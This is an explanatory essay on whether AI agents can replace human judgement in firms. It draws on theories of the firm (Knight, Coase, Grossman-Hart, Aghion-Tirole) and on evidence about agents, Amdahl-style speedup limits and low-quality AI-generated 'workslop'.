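# Can AI agents substitute for human judgement in firms?

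## What do judgement, agents and substitution mean here?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a browser, code or a bank account. Firms now give agents work that employees used to do, and economists and management scholars disagree about how much of a firm's work agents can take over. Suppose a shop that sells household goods gives an agent access to its sales records, its suppliers' websites and a payment account, and tells it to keep the shelves full. The agent finds that six desk lamps remain, compares prices, orders forty more and enters the delivery in the calendar. Whether the shop should sell desk lamps at all is a separate question, because the agent could order them without error for years while the shop went bankrupt from selling them. The answer depends on what people nearby will want next year, what else could fill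 the shelf, and what sort of shop the owner wants to have.

One view is that a corporation is fundamentally a structure of judgement about property, logistics and processes, and that automating the orders does not provide what makes it succeed. The opposing view is that machines are learning to choose what to stock, as they are learning other tasks.

### How an agent works

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical textbook, describes an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts, observes the consequences, and repeats this loop until it reaches the goal or runs out of budget. The reasoning part is usually a large language model, a program that developers train first to predict the next word in a text and then to give useful answers.

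In the shop, the loop might start with the goal of holding two weeks' stock of every product. The model writes a plan to check the stock, find what is running low, get prices and place orders. It then issues a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out, in this case a query to the stock database. The result comes back as text (six lamps in stock, eight sold last week), and the model works out the next step from the goal, the plan and everything that has happened so far. If the usual supplier has no lamps, the model searches for another supplier, although nobody wrote an instruction for that event.

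*Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, stresses the results an agent gets back at each step, because they are its only check on its own progress. An agent can also pause for a person's judgement at set checkpoints or when something blocks it, and developers often cap the number of steps. The guide warns that errors can compound. If the agent misreads the stock figure at the start, the order will be wrong even if every later step is correct.

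A chatbot may use the same language model as an agent, but it only produces text. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) gives a marketing example in which a generative system drafts copy when a marketer asks for it, whereas an agent finds the customers, writes to them, runs the campaign and revises it based on their replies. An agent's mistakes can therefore do damage sooner. If it places a bad order for lamps, the firm loses money at once, whereas a chatbot's bad advice about lamps costs nothing until somebody follows it.

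Older automation could act too, but only by rules that people had written beforehand. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, write that AI research in the 1960s and 1970s consisted mostly of such rules. The rules worked for chess and for factory robots in controlled settings, but by the 1980s it was clear that they could not handle the complexity of most other settings. For example, a shop's software might follow a rule to order forty lamps whenever the stock falls below ten. It will keep ordering after a rival opens next door and sells lamps at half the price, unless somebody wrote a rule for that case. Much current software falls between fixed rules and agents. Anthropic calls a system a "workflow" if a language model does the work but fixed code determines the order of the steps, and an "agent" if the model directs its own process. Some of Anthropic's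 customers use "agent" for both.

The definition is unsettled among researchers as well. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used products, declined to choose among the existing definitions and set four tests instead:

- Autonomy: the system does most of its work without continuous input from the user.
- Goal complexity: it can break a high-level objective into parts, which in practice means at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions.
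- Environmental interaction: it can choose its tools and change things on a computer, beyond conversing.
- Generality: it can handle vague instructions and new tasks.

A system can pass the autonomy test while still relying on a person for "critical determinations", so a product can count as an agent even if its user makes every choice that matters. Staufer and colleagues also note that they use words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without implying that the systems have intentions or consciousness.

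### Tasks, decisions and judgement

A task is a piece of work whose result somebody has specified, such as placing an order for forty lamps. A decision is a choice among actions, such as ordering forty lamps, twenty or none. Many decisions need no judgement, because a rule or a calculation settles them. Judgement is deciding what to do with resources when no rule or known probability settles the choice, and it includes deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Whether a decision needs judgement depends little on how much money is involved. A bank's software can use a formula to move millions between accounts overnight, while a shopkeeper deciding what to put on one free shelf may have only an opinion to rely on.

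Writers on firms use "judgement" in three senses, the oldest of which comes from the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) compared a champagne producer with a manufacturer. Some bottles in the producer's cellar burst. Nobody can predict which ones, but the proportion is nearly constant, so the producer counts the loss as a fixed cost and passes it on to the buyer. A manufacturer considering a large extension to his works can only estimate the outcome, and he cannot calculate how likely his estimate is to be wrong because there are too few similar cases. Knight used "risk" for situations like the producer's, where the distribution of outcomes over a group of cases is known, and "uncertainty" for those like the manufacturer's, where it is unknown. Economists now call the latter "Knightian uncertainty".

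In Knight's sense, a manufacturer exercises judgement when he forms an opinion about the future, estimates how far to trust it, and commits resources on the basis of both. Knight thought this capacity was the main thing that makes a person useful in business, and he built a theory of enterprise on it. In a world of perfect knowledge, he argued, managers might still exist, but they would be labourers doing a routine job. Under uncertainty, carrying out the work becomes secondary to "deciding what to do and how to do it". In his account, the people who decide also take responsibility for the result, because others will not accept their direction without some guarantee of payment.

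Knight drew a less sharp line between risk and uncertainty than later uses of his work suggest. He allowed that nothing is absolutely unique, that one could in principle count how many past factory extensions had succeeded, and that people do judge a man by the record of his earlier decisions. An agent that makes thousands of similar stocking decisions produces the group of cases that Knight's manufacturer lacked, so its error rate can be measured. But an owner may decide whether to open a second shop only once in a lifetime, so that decision produces no such record.

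Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb mean something narrower by the word. In their model a decision-maker chooses an action *x* without knowing the state of the world, θ. The payoff is *u*(*x*, θ). A prediction *s* gives a better idea of which state holds, written *F*(θ|*s*), and the decision-maker then picks the action with the highest expected payoff:

max over *x* of ∫ *u*(*x*, θ) d*F*(θ|*s*)

Standard decision theory takes the function *u* as given. Agrawal and colleagues ask how people come to know it, and they call the costly process of finding out "judgement". Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose software predicts a 10 per cent chance of fraud, and the bank earns $2 on a good payment and loses $98 on a fraudulent one. Approval then has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 98, or −$8. If refusal costs nothing, the bank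 should refuse. But if an honest customer who is refused takes business elsewhere, and this costs the bank $20, refusal has an expected value of 0.9 × −20, or −$18, and the bank should approve. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the decision depends on how much someone thinks the bank would lose by refusing an honest customer.

This model assumes, without testing, that only humans can judge. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb defended that assumption in 2019 by arguing that an AI could not work out people's preferences except through rudimentary experiments. Their 2025 paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, divides judgement into two abilities. Payoff judgement is knowing which action to take in a given state, and opportunity judgement is noticing that there is something to start or improve. Both differ from implementation skill, which is the ability to carry the action out.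 The expected gain rises steeply as a worker gets better at noticing improvements. If the worker spots the next improvement with probability γ, gains *M* from each, and stops at the first failure to spot one, the expected total is γ*M*/(1 − γ), which is *M* when γ is 0.5 and 9*M* when γ is 0.9. The 2025 model also allows generative AI to supply some of both kinds of judgement, which the earlier model ruled out by assumption.

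The remaining, everyday sense of judgement is applying a general rule to a particular case. For example, a shop that gives refunds within thirty days must decide whether to refund a customer who has been in hospital and comes back on the thirty-first. Peter Klein, an entrepreneurship scholar, partly means this when he says in Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026) that judgement requires discernment where rules are incomplete and values conflict. Knight had described a commercial version, in which fire insurers sort buildings into classes, set a rate for each class, and then adjust the rate for the special circumstances of one building. He was not sure that such adjustment differs from drawing finer classes. If it does not, a system that has learned from enough past cases could do this kind of judging, and the hard cases would be those unlike any it had learned from.

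A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A model trained on ten thousand old refund decisions might handle the customer from the hospital as well as any shop assistant would, but those decisions would contain almost no information about whether to open a second shop. So a claim that AI can or cannot "judge" means little until we know which sense of the word the speaker intends.

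### Why there are firms at all

The British economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms exist if prices can coordinate production by themselves. He observed that a workman who moves from one department to another does so because someone orders him to, not because relative prices have changed. He argued that firms exist because using the market has a cost. Buyers must discover prices and negotiate a separate contract for every exchange. A firm replaces many such contracts with one, under which an employee agrees, for pay, to follow directions within certain limits. This suits an employer who cannot say in advance what work will need doing. The firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing on the market or leaving it to another firm. Its growth is limited partly because stretched managers make mistakes.

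In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare the open-ended employment contract to the problem of telling an AI agent what to aim for. A designer cannot specify every behaviour they want, just as an employer cannot write a complete contract. They conclude that even if agents optimise, nobody can be sure what they are optimising. An employer who leaves details out of a contract relies on being able to direct the employee later, whereas an owner who leaves them to an agent relies on whatever its training has produced.

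Coase also argued against Knight that people with better judgement can profit from it without running a firm, because they can sell advice, which every business buys. By the same reasoning, a firm could buy judgement from a machine while a human owner stayed in charge. Coase distinguished initiative, which means forecasting and making new contracts, from management, which means rearranging resources the firm already controls as prices change. An agent that reallocates shelf space when the price of lamps rises is doing management in this sense. Stopping lamp sales and signing a lease on a repair workshop would be initiative.

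### Three questions about substitution

Substitution means replacing human judgement with an agent's without getting worse results. It is more than delegation, which only gives the agent the power to decide or act. An owner can delegate the stocking of a shop to an agent and lose money on it. Substitution also differs from support, where the agent helps prepare a decision that a person makes. Whether agents can substitute for human judgement in firms depends on the answers to three questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

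Can agents do the drafting, filing, scheduling, ordering and reporting that surround decisions? This routine work is often called busywork, though much of it is necessary. Tests on real office tasks can answer the question, as long as they include the time people spend checking and fixing the output.

Testing whether agents can make the decisions means comparing the results of their choices with those of a competent person in the same position, including in cases that no rule covers. Most such decisions in a firm call for derived judgement, which is judgement within goals and limits that someone else has set.

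To do without a human decision-maker, a firm would need agents capable of original judgement, which means setting the firm's goals. A firm could hand over nearly all its daily decisions and still need a person to do this. Bohnsack and de Wet imagine an "autonomous business model" in which agents handle pricing, inventory, marketing and customers, while the owners still set the goals and constraints, much as the passenger in a self-driving car sets the destination. The most direct evidence on whether agents can supply original judgement comes from experiments in which they run a whole business.

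Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, go further and model agents that form firms of their own. They return to Coase's puzzle of why one giant firm does not employ everyone. In their worked example, output per worker is highest in a firm of size

*m*\* = 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1

where *y* is the members' average ability to coordinate with one another. Human specialists with *y* = 0.75 do best in firms of six. At 0.95 the best size is 34, and from 1 upwards there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Humans stay below 1 in the model because their attention is limited, much of their knowledge is hard to pass on, and their private aims diverge. Copies of one AI system might escape all three limits, and very large firms staffed mostly by AI could then displace human ones. Imas and colleagues present this as a scenario and not a forecast, and they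 consider current models still fairly poor at coordinating. They also suppose that the copies carry out a common objective, which leaves open whether a human owner would still have to choose it.

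## In what sense is a corporation a structure of judgement?

The view that a corporation is a structure of judgement rests on an argument with four steps:

1. A firm's assets have many possible uses, and nobody knows all of them in advance.
2. No contract can therefore settle every use beforehand.
3. Someone has to decide what the contracts leave open, and the right to do so belongs to the owner.
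4. One owner cannot make every decision, so a firm arranges who decides what.

Economists and management scholars developed the parts of this argument separately and for different purposes, and no single writer makes the whole of it. A hypothetical grocery distributor, which buys food in bulk and delivers it by van to two hundred small shops, can illustrate how the parts fit together. It has to choose which depot to lease, which shop goes short when stock runs out, and when a driver may leave goods without a signature.

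### Property: which depot to lease

The distributor can lease a large warehouse beside the motorway or a smaller one with a cold store near the city centre. A spreadsheet can compare rent, fuel and drivers' hours for the current customers. But the lease runs for ten years, and nobody knows the probability that small shops will survive that long, that they will want chilled meals, or that a florist would pay to use the cold store at weekends. The owner makes this decision, or a board makes it on behalf of the shareholders.

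Unforeseen uses like the florist's are central to the theory of the firm that Nicolai Foss and Peter Klein built with several co-authors. *The Entrepreneurial Organization of Heterogeneous Capital* (Foss, Foss and colleagues, 2007) calls the characteristics, functions and possible uses that an entrepreneur sees in an asset its "attributes". Even a copying machine has many attributes, because different people can use it at different times for different kinds of copying. Owners discover more attributes as they use an asset, or create them by thinking of new uses. The paper contrasts real assets with "shmoo", the economist Paul Samuelson's name for imaginary capital that anyone can use for any purpose at no cost. If all capital were shmoo, people could write contracts covering every use of an asset, and it would matter little who owned it.

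Real assets also tend to become harder to redirect as work proceeds. Once a factory has stamped metal into part of a Ferrari chassis, for example, the metal is not much use for making a toaster (Foss, Klein and Linder, 2013, *Organizations and Markets*). Similarly, a distributor that has fitted out a depot for milk will lose money if it has to switch to tinned food.

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) explains who decides when a contract does not cover a situation. Suppose a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a further print run would be profitable. If the contract does not mention a further run, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to do it. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right of control. Such rights cover every use of an asset that the owner has not given away by contract, and owning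 the asset means holding them.

Their model has two dates. At the first, two firms sign a contract, and their managers then put money and effort into the relationship in ways that a contract cannot specify. At the second, the circumstances become clear and the owners decide how to use their assets. The managers can renegotiate at no cost, so they always reach the best decision available given what they have already invested. Ownership affects how they share the gains, which affects how much they invest beforehand. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the extra print run would earn $10,000 after costs. If the printer owns the press, he can refuse to print unless the publisher gives him half, and a publisher who expects this will spend less on promoting the book. If the publisher owns the press, she keeps more of the money, but the printer has less reason to run it well. Grossman and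 Hart conclude that one firm should buy another only when control improves the work of the buyer's managers more than losing control harms the work of the seller's.

Nobody in this model needs judgement in Knight's sense. Both managers have the same information, and at the second date they agree on the best action whoever owns the press. The model therefore shows who has the right to fill the gaps in a contract, but not that filling them well takes special ability.

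The distributor's lease has gaps of this kind. It gives the distributor certain uses of the building and leaves the rest with the landlord. If it does not mention a second cold store, then on Grossman and Hart's account the landlord decides whether the distributor may build one. A company that chooses between leasing and buying also chooses who will make decisions about the building that nobody has thought of yet.

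Foss and colleagues connect ownership with judgement by explaining why people with good judgement cannot simply sell it. An entrepreneur may be convinced that the city depot will be profitable, yet be unable to explain why in a way others can check. Employers will not pay a wage for an ability they cannot measure, so the entrepreneur puts capital at risk, acquires the assets and hires other people. Coase pointed out that such a person could sell advice instead. Foss and colleagues reply in *Organizations and Markets* that a firm must still judge whether to follow the advice it buys. If a property consultant recommends the motorway site, someone at the distributor has to decide whether to believe him.

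This reply shows that a decision always remains, but it may be very small. An owner who accepts whatever the consultant recommends has decided almost nothing. The 2007 paper's argument that judgement "can never be fully delegated" has a similar weakness. It relies on the fact that owners keep the residual rights, so they remain the decision-makers of last resort however much they hand over to managers. In the paper, even passive investors count as active, because they choose how much to intervene. By that standard, a pension fund that holds the distributor's shares among thousands of others exercises judgement over the depot, even if nobody at the fund knows the depot exists.

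Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, gives shareholders a larger part. He argues that business policy consists mostly of experiments based on managers' guesses about the future. Investors who trade shares bring a wide range of knowledge to judging whether an experiment is working. His main example is the conglomerates of the 1960s, whose managers bought unrelated businesses and decided among themselves where the capital should go. The conglomerates did badly, and outsiders later bought many of them and sold off the parts. Langlois attributes this partly to managers often being worse placed than a financial market to evaluate businesses unlike their own. If he is right, some of the judgement about the distributor's depot comes from people outside the company who are deciding whether to hold its shares.

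Takeovers provide some evidence that such decisions are experiments. The 2007 paper cites research in which measures of managers' control over a firm did not, in general, predict whether its acquisitions would succeed in the long run. But buyers were significantly more likely to sell an acquisition if it was part of a cluster of mergers in the same industry, and these clusters often follow shocks such as a change in regulation. Foss and colleagues infer that the buyers were revising forecasts made under uncertainty. The pattern fits that explanation, but it would look much the same if success depended on luck and nobody had good judgement.

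### Logistics: which shop goes short

One morning the dairy delivers sixty crates of milk when the shops have ordered a hundred, and the depot manager has until six o'clock to decide who goes short. A rule could give every shop 60 per cent of its order, but the manager knows that one shop still has yesterday's milk, another supplies a school, and a third shopkeeper has been talking to a rival distributor. No rule covers how to weigh that shopkeeper's loyalty against milk for the school's breakfasts.

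*Original and Derived Judgment* (Foss, Foss and Klein, 2006) would call the manager's decision derived judgement. In the paper's theory, original judgement belongs only to owners, but they may delegate a wide range of decisions to subordinates, whom it calls "proxy-entrepreneurs". In his article for Baylor University, Klein adds that original judgement includes accepting responsibility for the outcome. Here, the distributor's owner has decided to serve small shops and to keep them as customers even at some cost. The manager works out what that requires on a morning when milk is short.

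The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the classic reason for leaving such decisions to someone nearby. He argued that much useful knowledge concerns "particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing idle or a surplus that could fill a gap in supplies. Knowing about the milk in the back fridge is very close to his examples. Hayek thought that such knowledge could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. He concluded that planners must leave the decision to the "man on the spot".

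Hayek was writing about the planning of whole economies, and his argument applies less neatly inside a firm. He knew that people on the spot also need information about the wider world, and he thought they got it from prices. But the distributor's shops all pay the same contract price for milk, so the price does not show which shop needs it most. A firm can invent internal prices, for instance by charging each sales team for space in a van. *Organizations and Markets* follows the economist Murray Rothbard in arguing that such artificial prices contain less information than market prices. Technology has also weakened Hayek's argument, since a head office can now see what each shop sold in the past hour, though it still cannot see what the third shopkeeper said to the driver last week unless somebody wrote it down.

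Foss and colleagues add to Coase's case for employing people instead of contracting with them by arguing that the best arrangement is unknown and someone has to experiment. Suppose the distributor wants to find out whether drivers would share out scarce milk better than the depot manager does. It can tell its employees to try this on Tuesdays and compare the results. If the drivers were independent hauliers, any of them could refuse or ask for more money. The paper uses "authority" to mean the right to reassign decisions among team members without renegotiating, and to penalise those who use their decisions badly.

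Giving people discretion also has drawbacks. The depot manager might use the shortage to favour a cousin's shop. Foss and colleagues call this destructive entrepreneurship, because the person discovers a new use of the firm's assets that leaves everyone together worse off. Productive entrepreneurship is the opposite, as when a franchisee notices a local taste that leads to a new product for the whole chain. A strict rule about milk would stop the manager from helping the cousin, but also from helping the school. Some firms have chosen looser control. The manufacturer 3M, for example, gives its research staff time to use largely as they wish. Foss and Klein (2012), in *Internal organization*, link this trend to more varied products and faster-changing markets, in which employees at every level have to decide quickly.

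The owner therefore has to judge other people's judgement. Foss and colleagues concede in *Organizations and Markets* that the literature they draw on contains little about how owners do this. The theory implies that someone has to find out whether a distributor's depot manager is good at sharing out milk, but it offers little guidance on how.

### Process: when a driver may skip a signature

A distributor requires customers to sign for every delivery. A driver arrives with frozen food and finds the shop locked. The shopkeeper has messaged him from a hospital, asking him to leave the boxes with a neighbour. No rule can settle whether this shopkeeper might later deny receiving the food, and the driver knows more about that than anyone at the depot. The operations manager wrote the rule and has the right to enforce it, but in practice the driver decides because the food is thawing.

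Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model a superior and a subordinate look for a good course of action. The superior learns what every option is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she chooses the option she prefers, which is worth *B* to her. If she is not, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, since a blind choice of her own could be disastrous. His proposal is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is at most 1 and is higher the more closely their interests agree. Informing herself costs her *g*(*E*), so her expected payoff is

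*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

Suppose the operations manager looks into one locked-door case in five, drivers know the right answer in four out of five, and *α* is 0.75. She then makes the decision herself in 20 per cent of cases and approves the driver's choice in 64 per cent. In the remaining 16 per cent neither of them knows enough, and the goods go back to the depot. Her payoff is 0.68*B* before the cost of informing herself. She has all the formal authority, yet the drivers effectively make more than three times as many decisions as she does.

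She could take back control by investigating more cases, but the drivers would then put less effort into learning about customers. A driver gains from his own knowledge only when she is uninformed, so his reward for learning is proportional to 1 − *E*. If she looked into half the cases instead of a fifth, that reward would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 of its full value. Aghion and Tirole also find that subordinates gain more real authority when their superior has many people to supervise or when a decision is urgent. An organisation chart records formal authority, so it can be a poor guide to who exercises judgement in a firm.

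### The firm as contracts or as resources

Other theories of the firm rely much less on judgement. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1976 that a firm is a legal fiction that serves as a "nexus" for contracts. On this view, the distributor is only a convenient name for a set of agreements with drivers, shops, lenders and a landlord. Langlois recounts that they saw little sense in distinguishing what is inside a firm from what is outside it. Much of the distributor fits this description. The driver's duties come from a contract, and an independent haulier might do the same work on nearly the same terms.

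For Grossman and Hart, ownership determines what is inside a firm and what is outside it. An insurance company can sell policies through employees or independent agents, and it can pay both by commission. The important difference is that an independent agent owns the client list and an employee does not. Langlois adds an objection from company law. If a shareholder in the distributor goes bankrupt, that shareholder's creditors cannot seize the vans. The distributor could not arrange this protection by contract, because it would have to bargain with every present and future creditor of every shareholder. Some features of a corporation therefore have to come from law.

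Langlois's own account does not make the corporation a structure of judgement either. He describes it as a legal boundary within which people can share complex information and materials without having to measure and price each exchange, and without outsiders needing to know how they do it. What happens inside may look like a hierarchy or a political coalition, but in his view the corporation's nature lies in its legal design. He uses judgement to explain why someone must own the company, since no contract can foresee every decision. If he is right, judgement helps explain why corporations exist, but saying that a corporation fundamentally consists of judgement overstates its role.

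Researchers who view the firm as a bundle of resources, an idea associated with Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), try to explain why some firms do better than others, a question that theories of contracts mostly leave aside. They look for the answer in combinations of resources, including knowledge, that rivals cannot easily copy. The distributor may beat its competitors because its drivers know which shops have a back entrance and its managers have worked together for fifteen years. In *Organizations and Markets*, Foss and colleagues note that such knowledge is often tacit, meaning that people cannot fully put it into words, and that it depends on a firm's history. If so, a firm might prosper because of what it has inherited, even if its present owner chooses badly. A defender of judgement can answer that somebody must combine the resources and know which combinations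 work. The 2007 paper quotes the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who argue that efficient production comes from knowing more accurately what resources can do, not from having better ones.

### How much of a firm runs on routines?

The distributor could turn the driver's decision at the locked door into a rule. For example, drivers might leave goods worth up to $300 without a signature at any shop that has paid on time for two years. Most locked doors would then require no judgement. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argue in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that firms consist largely of such routines, which are settled ways of working that people repeat without deciding afresh each time. If 4,900 of the company's 5,000 monthly deliveries followed the rules, someone with no judgement could take over the business and the next week's milk would still arrive.

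This is a serious objection to the claim that a corporation is a structure of judgement. If firms run mostly on routines, they can automate much more than the claim implies, including many choices that once needed a manager. Sharing out milk could become a routine too, once a system had several hundred past shortages to learn from. Firms would then need less derived judgement as their records accumulated.

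Hayek's essay contains support for both sides. He wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change", which implies that a firm in a settled world could run on routines alone. But he denied that business is settled, and complained that many people believed a company runs more or less mechanically once it has built its plant. In his view, managers have to struggle constantly to keep costs from rising, and firms with the same equipment produce at very different costs. He called this a commonplace of business experience but gave no figures. If he was right, equipment cannot explain the differences in cost, but better routines might explain them as well as better judgement would.

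The usual reply to the objection is that someone must choose the routines and revise them. Someone at the distributor picked $300 and two years, and someone must notice when those numbers stop making sense, for instance when a wave of shop closures leaves the company with unpaid bills. Foss and colleagues describe such revision as a controlled experiment, in which a manager changes a few aspects of the work at a time to trace their effects.

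But revising a rule can also become routine. The distributor could raise the limit to $500 on half its routes for three months, compare the losses and keep the better rule. Software could repeat this indefinitely. Someone would still have to decide what "better" means, because with a higher limit the distributor might lose more goods but keep more customers. And tests of the signature rule would be little help to an owner deciding whether to deliver to households instead of shops.

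How often such questions come up depends on the business. Foss and Klein argue in *The Context of Entrepreneurial Judgment* that a firm's need to experiment depends on its market, including how fast customers' preferences and technology change. A distributor of table salt might keep the same routines for years, while a distributor of chilled meals would have to rewrite its routines every season.

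## Why might agents that do the busywork fail to make a firm succeed?

If a firm depends heavily on judgement, agents could take over most of its paperwork without making it any more successful. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A firm succeeds mainly by choosing well what to make, for whom and with which resources.
2. Agents that do the busywork multiply execution but leave those choices as they were.
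3. More execution of a poor choice does not improve it.

It follows that a firm with a bad plan will not succeed by handing its busywork to agents.

Whether success depends mainly on such choices is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a fashion label and a payroll bureau. How agents affect a firm's work is also an empirical question. They might add less finished work than they appear to, which would strengthen the conclusion, or they might weaken it by freeing people from paperwork to make better choices. That execution cannot improve a poor choice is closer to a matter of logic. A shop whose lamps nobody wants gains nothing by ordering them faster, and some agent-run businesses have been busy without selling much. But carrying out a poor choice can reveal that it is poor, sometimes early enough for the firm to reverse it.

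### How much faster can a project go?

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a part takes a share *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a shop needs 100 days to launch a new range of products. Execution, such as writing to suppliers and building web pages, takes 70 days, and deciding what to sell takes 30. If agents make execution ten times faster, it takes 7 days and the whole project takes 37, which is 2.7 times faster. Even if execution took no time, the 30 days of deciding would remain, so faster execution alone can't make the project more than about 3.3 times faster.

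Automation speeds up a project much less when the automated part is a small share of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, calculates that drafting twenty times faster makes a project only 1.235 times faster if drafting took a fifth of the time. The paper adds that steps in real work can overlap. People can start checking one part while an agent drafts the next, which saves more time. But if a shop's owner reviews plans only on Fridays, finishing a plan on Tuesday instead of Thursday saves no time.

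*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's reasoning to human judgement. It divides a task into many small decisions and calls a decision "novel" if the agent cannot reliably infer what the person wants. People have to specify the novel decisions and also check and correct the agent's work. In a simulation where 30 per cent of decisions were novel, a much better agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but a task twice as long still took twice the effort. The simulation only shows what follows from the model's assumptions, and Liang discusses how these could fail. One high-level choice may settle many small ones. An agent might also learn during the task. For example, after hearing why the owner rejected three lamps, it might need no instructions about the fourth. Liang thinks the model is most likely to be wrong because of this kind of learning.

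### More projects, less attention

If a firm uses the time agents save to take on more projects, its owner has less time for each one, and more of them may fail. Suppose a firm launches ten products a year and 10 per cent succeed, which gives it one success. Its owner has 300 hours a year for choosing and steering products, or thirty hours for each. If agents let the firm launch thirty products, she has only ten hours for each. At the same success rate, the firm would get three successes. But if the loss of attention cuts the rate to 3 per cent, it would average 0.9 successes and have to pay for about 29 failures instead of nine. It would need a rate of about 3.3 per cent to match its original one success.

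These numbers are invented, and the rate has to fall a long way, by two thirds, before the firm gets fewer successes. The owner might also keep to ten products and use the time the agents save to think longer about each. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study work in which the quality of one task affects the value of the others. As an illustration, suppose a product's value is the quality of its design times the quality of its execution, at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Perfect execution would raise this only to 0.5. If the owner also used the time saved to improve the design to 0.7, the value would rise to 0.7. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and so has more for the other essential tasks. On this account, agents that only do busywork can still improve judgement by giving people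 more time for it.

### Work that only looks finished

The calculations so far have assumed that agents and other AI tools produce usable work. In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated memos, reports and other content that looks polished but does little to advance the task. The recipient has to work out what it means, check it or redo it.

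The evidence comes from a survey by Stanford University's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching. According to BetterUp, 40 per cent of 1,150 full-time US desk workers had received workslop in the previous month, and each case took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The yearly figure is correct only if the $186 applies just to the 40 per cent or so who received workslop, because applying it to everyone would give about $22 million. On another page, BetterUp gives the sample as 1,004 and reports that 54 per cent of managers received workslop, against 38.5 per cent of non-managers.

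All these figures are based on respondents' memories and estimates. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as workslop, and they could not always know whether a colleague had used AI. The figures also don't show how many bad memos the same colleagues would have written without AI.

A separate paper, *Workslop*, describes a representative survey of 962 US desk workers, 38 per cent of whom reported receiving workslop. Those recipients spent an average of about 3.4 hours a month dealing with it, or roughly 2 per cent of a full-time month. Whether this cancels the benefits of AI depends on how much of a job AI helps with. Someone who saves 15 per cent of the time on a fifth of her work saves 3 per cent overall, only slightly more than the average recipient loses.

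*Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 53 per cent of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or poor. The article, which BetterUp's chief executive co-wrote, attributes workslop more to management than to technology. It found that 41 per cent of employees said their leaders encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions, and that people who felt competent and in control of the tools were half as likely to produce workslop. These are correlations, and careful workers may simply feel more in control. If the article is right, though, much of the waste comes from managers' poor judgement about where to use AI.

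In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9 per cent) reported the same shift, saying that AI had moved work to the reader instead of removing it. One complained about colleagues who send AI-generated documents with a request to verify them: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" The reader may also be a customer. Fahn and Li recount that the consultancy Deloitte Australia agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report that cited nonexistent papers.

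Rare failures like this can slow a whole office even if the average task takes less time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model tasks that wait for a team's attention. For a team that supplies one hour of attention per hour, the average wait before anyone starts on a task is

*W* = *λq* / 2(1 − *λm*)

where *λ* is the number of tasks arriving per hour, *m* is the average human time per task, and *q* is the average of that time squared. Squaring gives a few very long tasks a large effect. Suppose a task done by hand always takes one hour. With AI it takes 18 minutes of checking, but one task in twenty comes back and needs ten more hours. The average falls to 48 minutes. Yet if a task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 30 minutes to about two and a quarter hours.

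The result changes when the team is close to overload. With 0.98 tasks arriving per hour, the wait is 24.5 hours by hand and about 12 with AI, because the lower average time per task slows the growth of the backlog. Bartolucci and Vivo also find that busy reviewers have good reason to check fewer drafts, so more errors get through when the office is least able to deal with them. These results come from a model, not from measurements in a firm.

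Matthias Holweg, who teaches operations management at Oxford, and Thomas Davenport of Babson College think AI can cause "knowledge decay", in which errors in AI-generated work accumulate until employees no longer trust their firm's own documents (The Next Web, *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*, 2026). For example, an agent might put a wrong figure in a summary of the lamp market, a planner might copy it into a forecast, and a buyer might then order lamps based on that forecast. If this happens often, automating busywork makes judgement worse, because people base their decisions on those documents. Nobody has yet tested the idea in a controlled study. Holweg and Davenport do not reject AI in general, and Tangermann's *Companies That Embraced AI Are Now Rotting Away* quotes their view that a firm's own models or data "may well add value".

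### Electric motors in old factories

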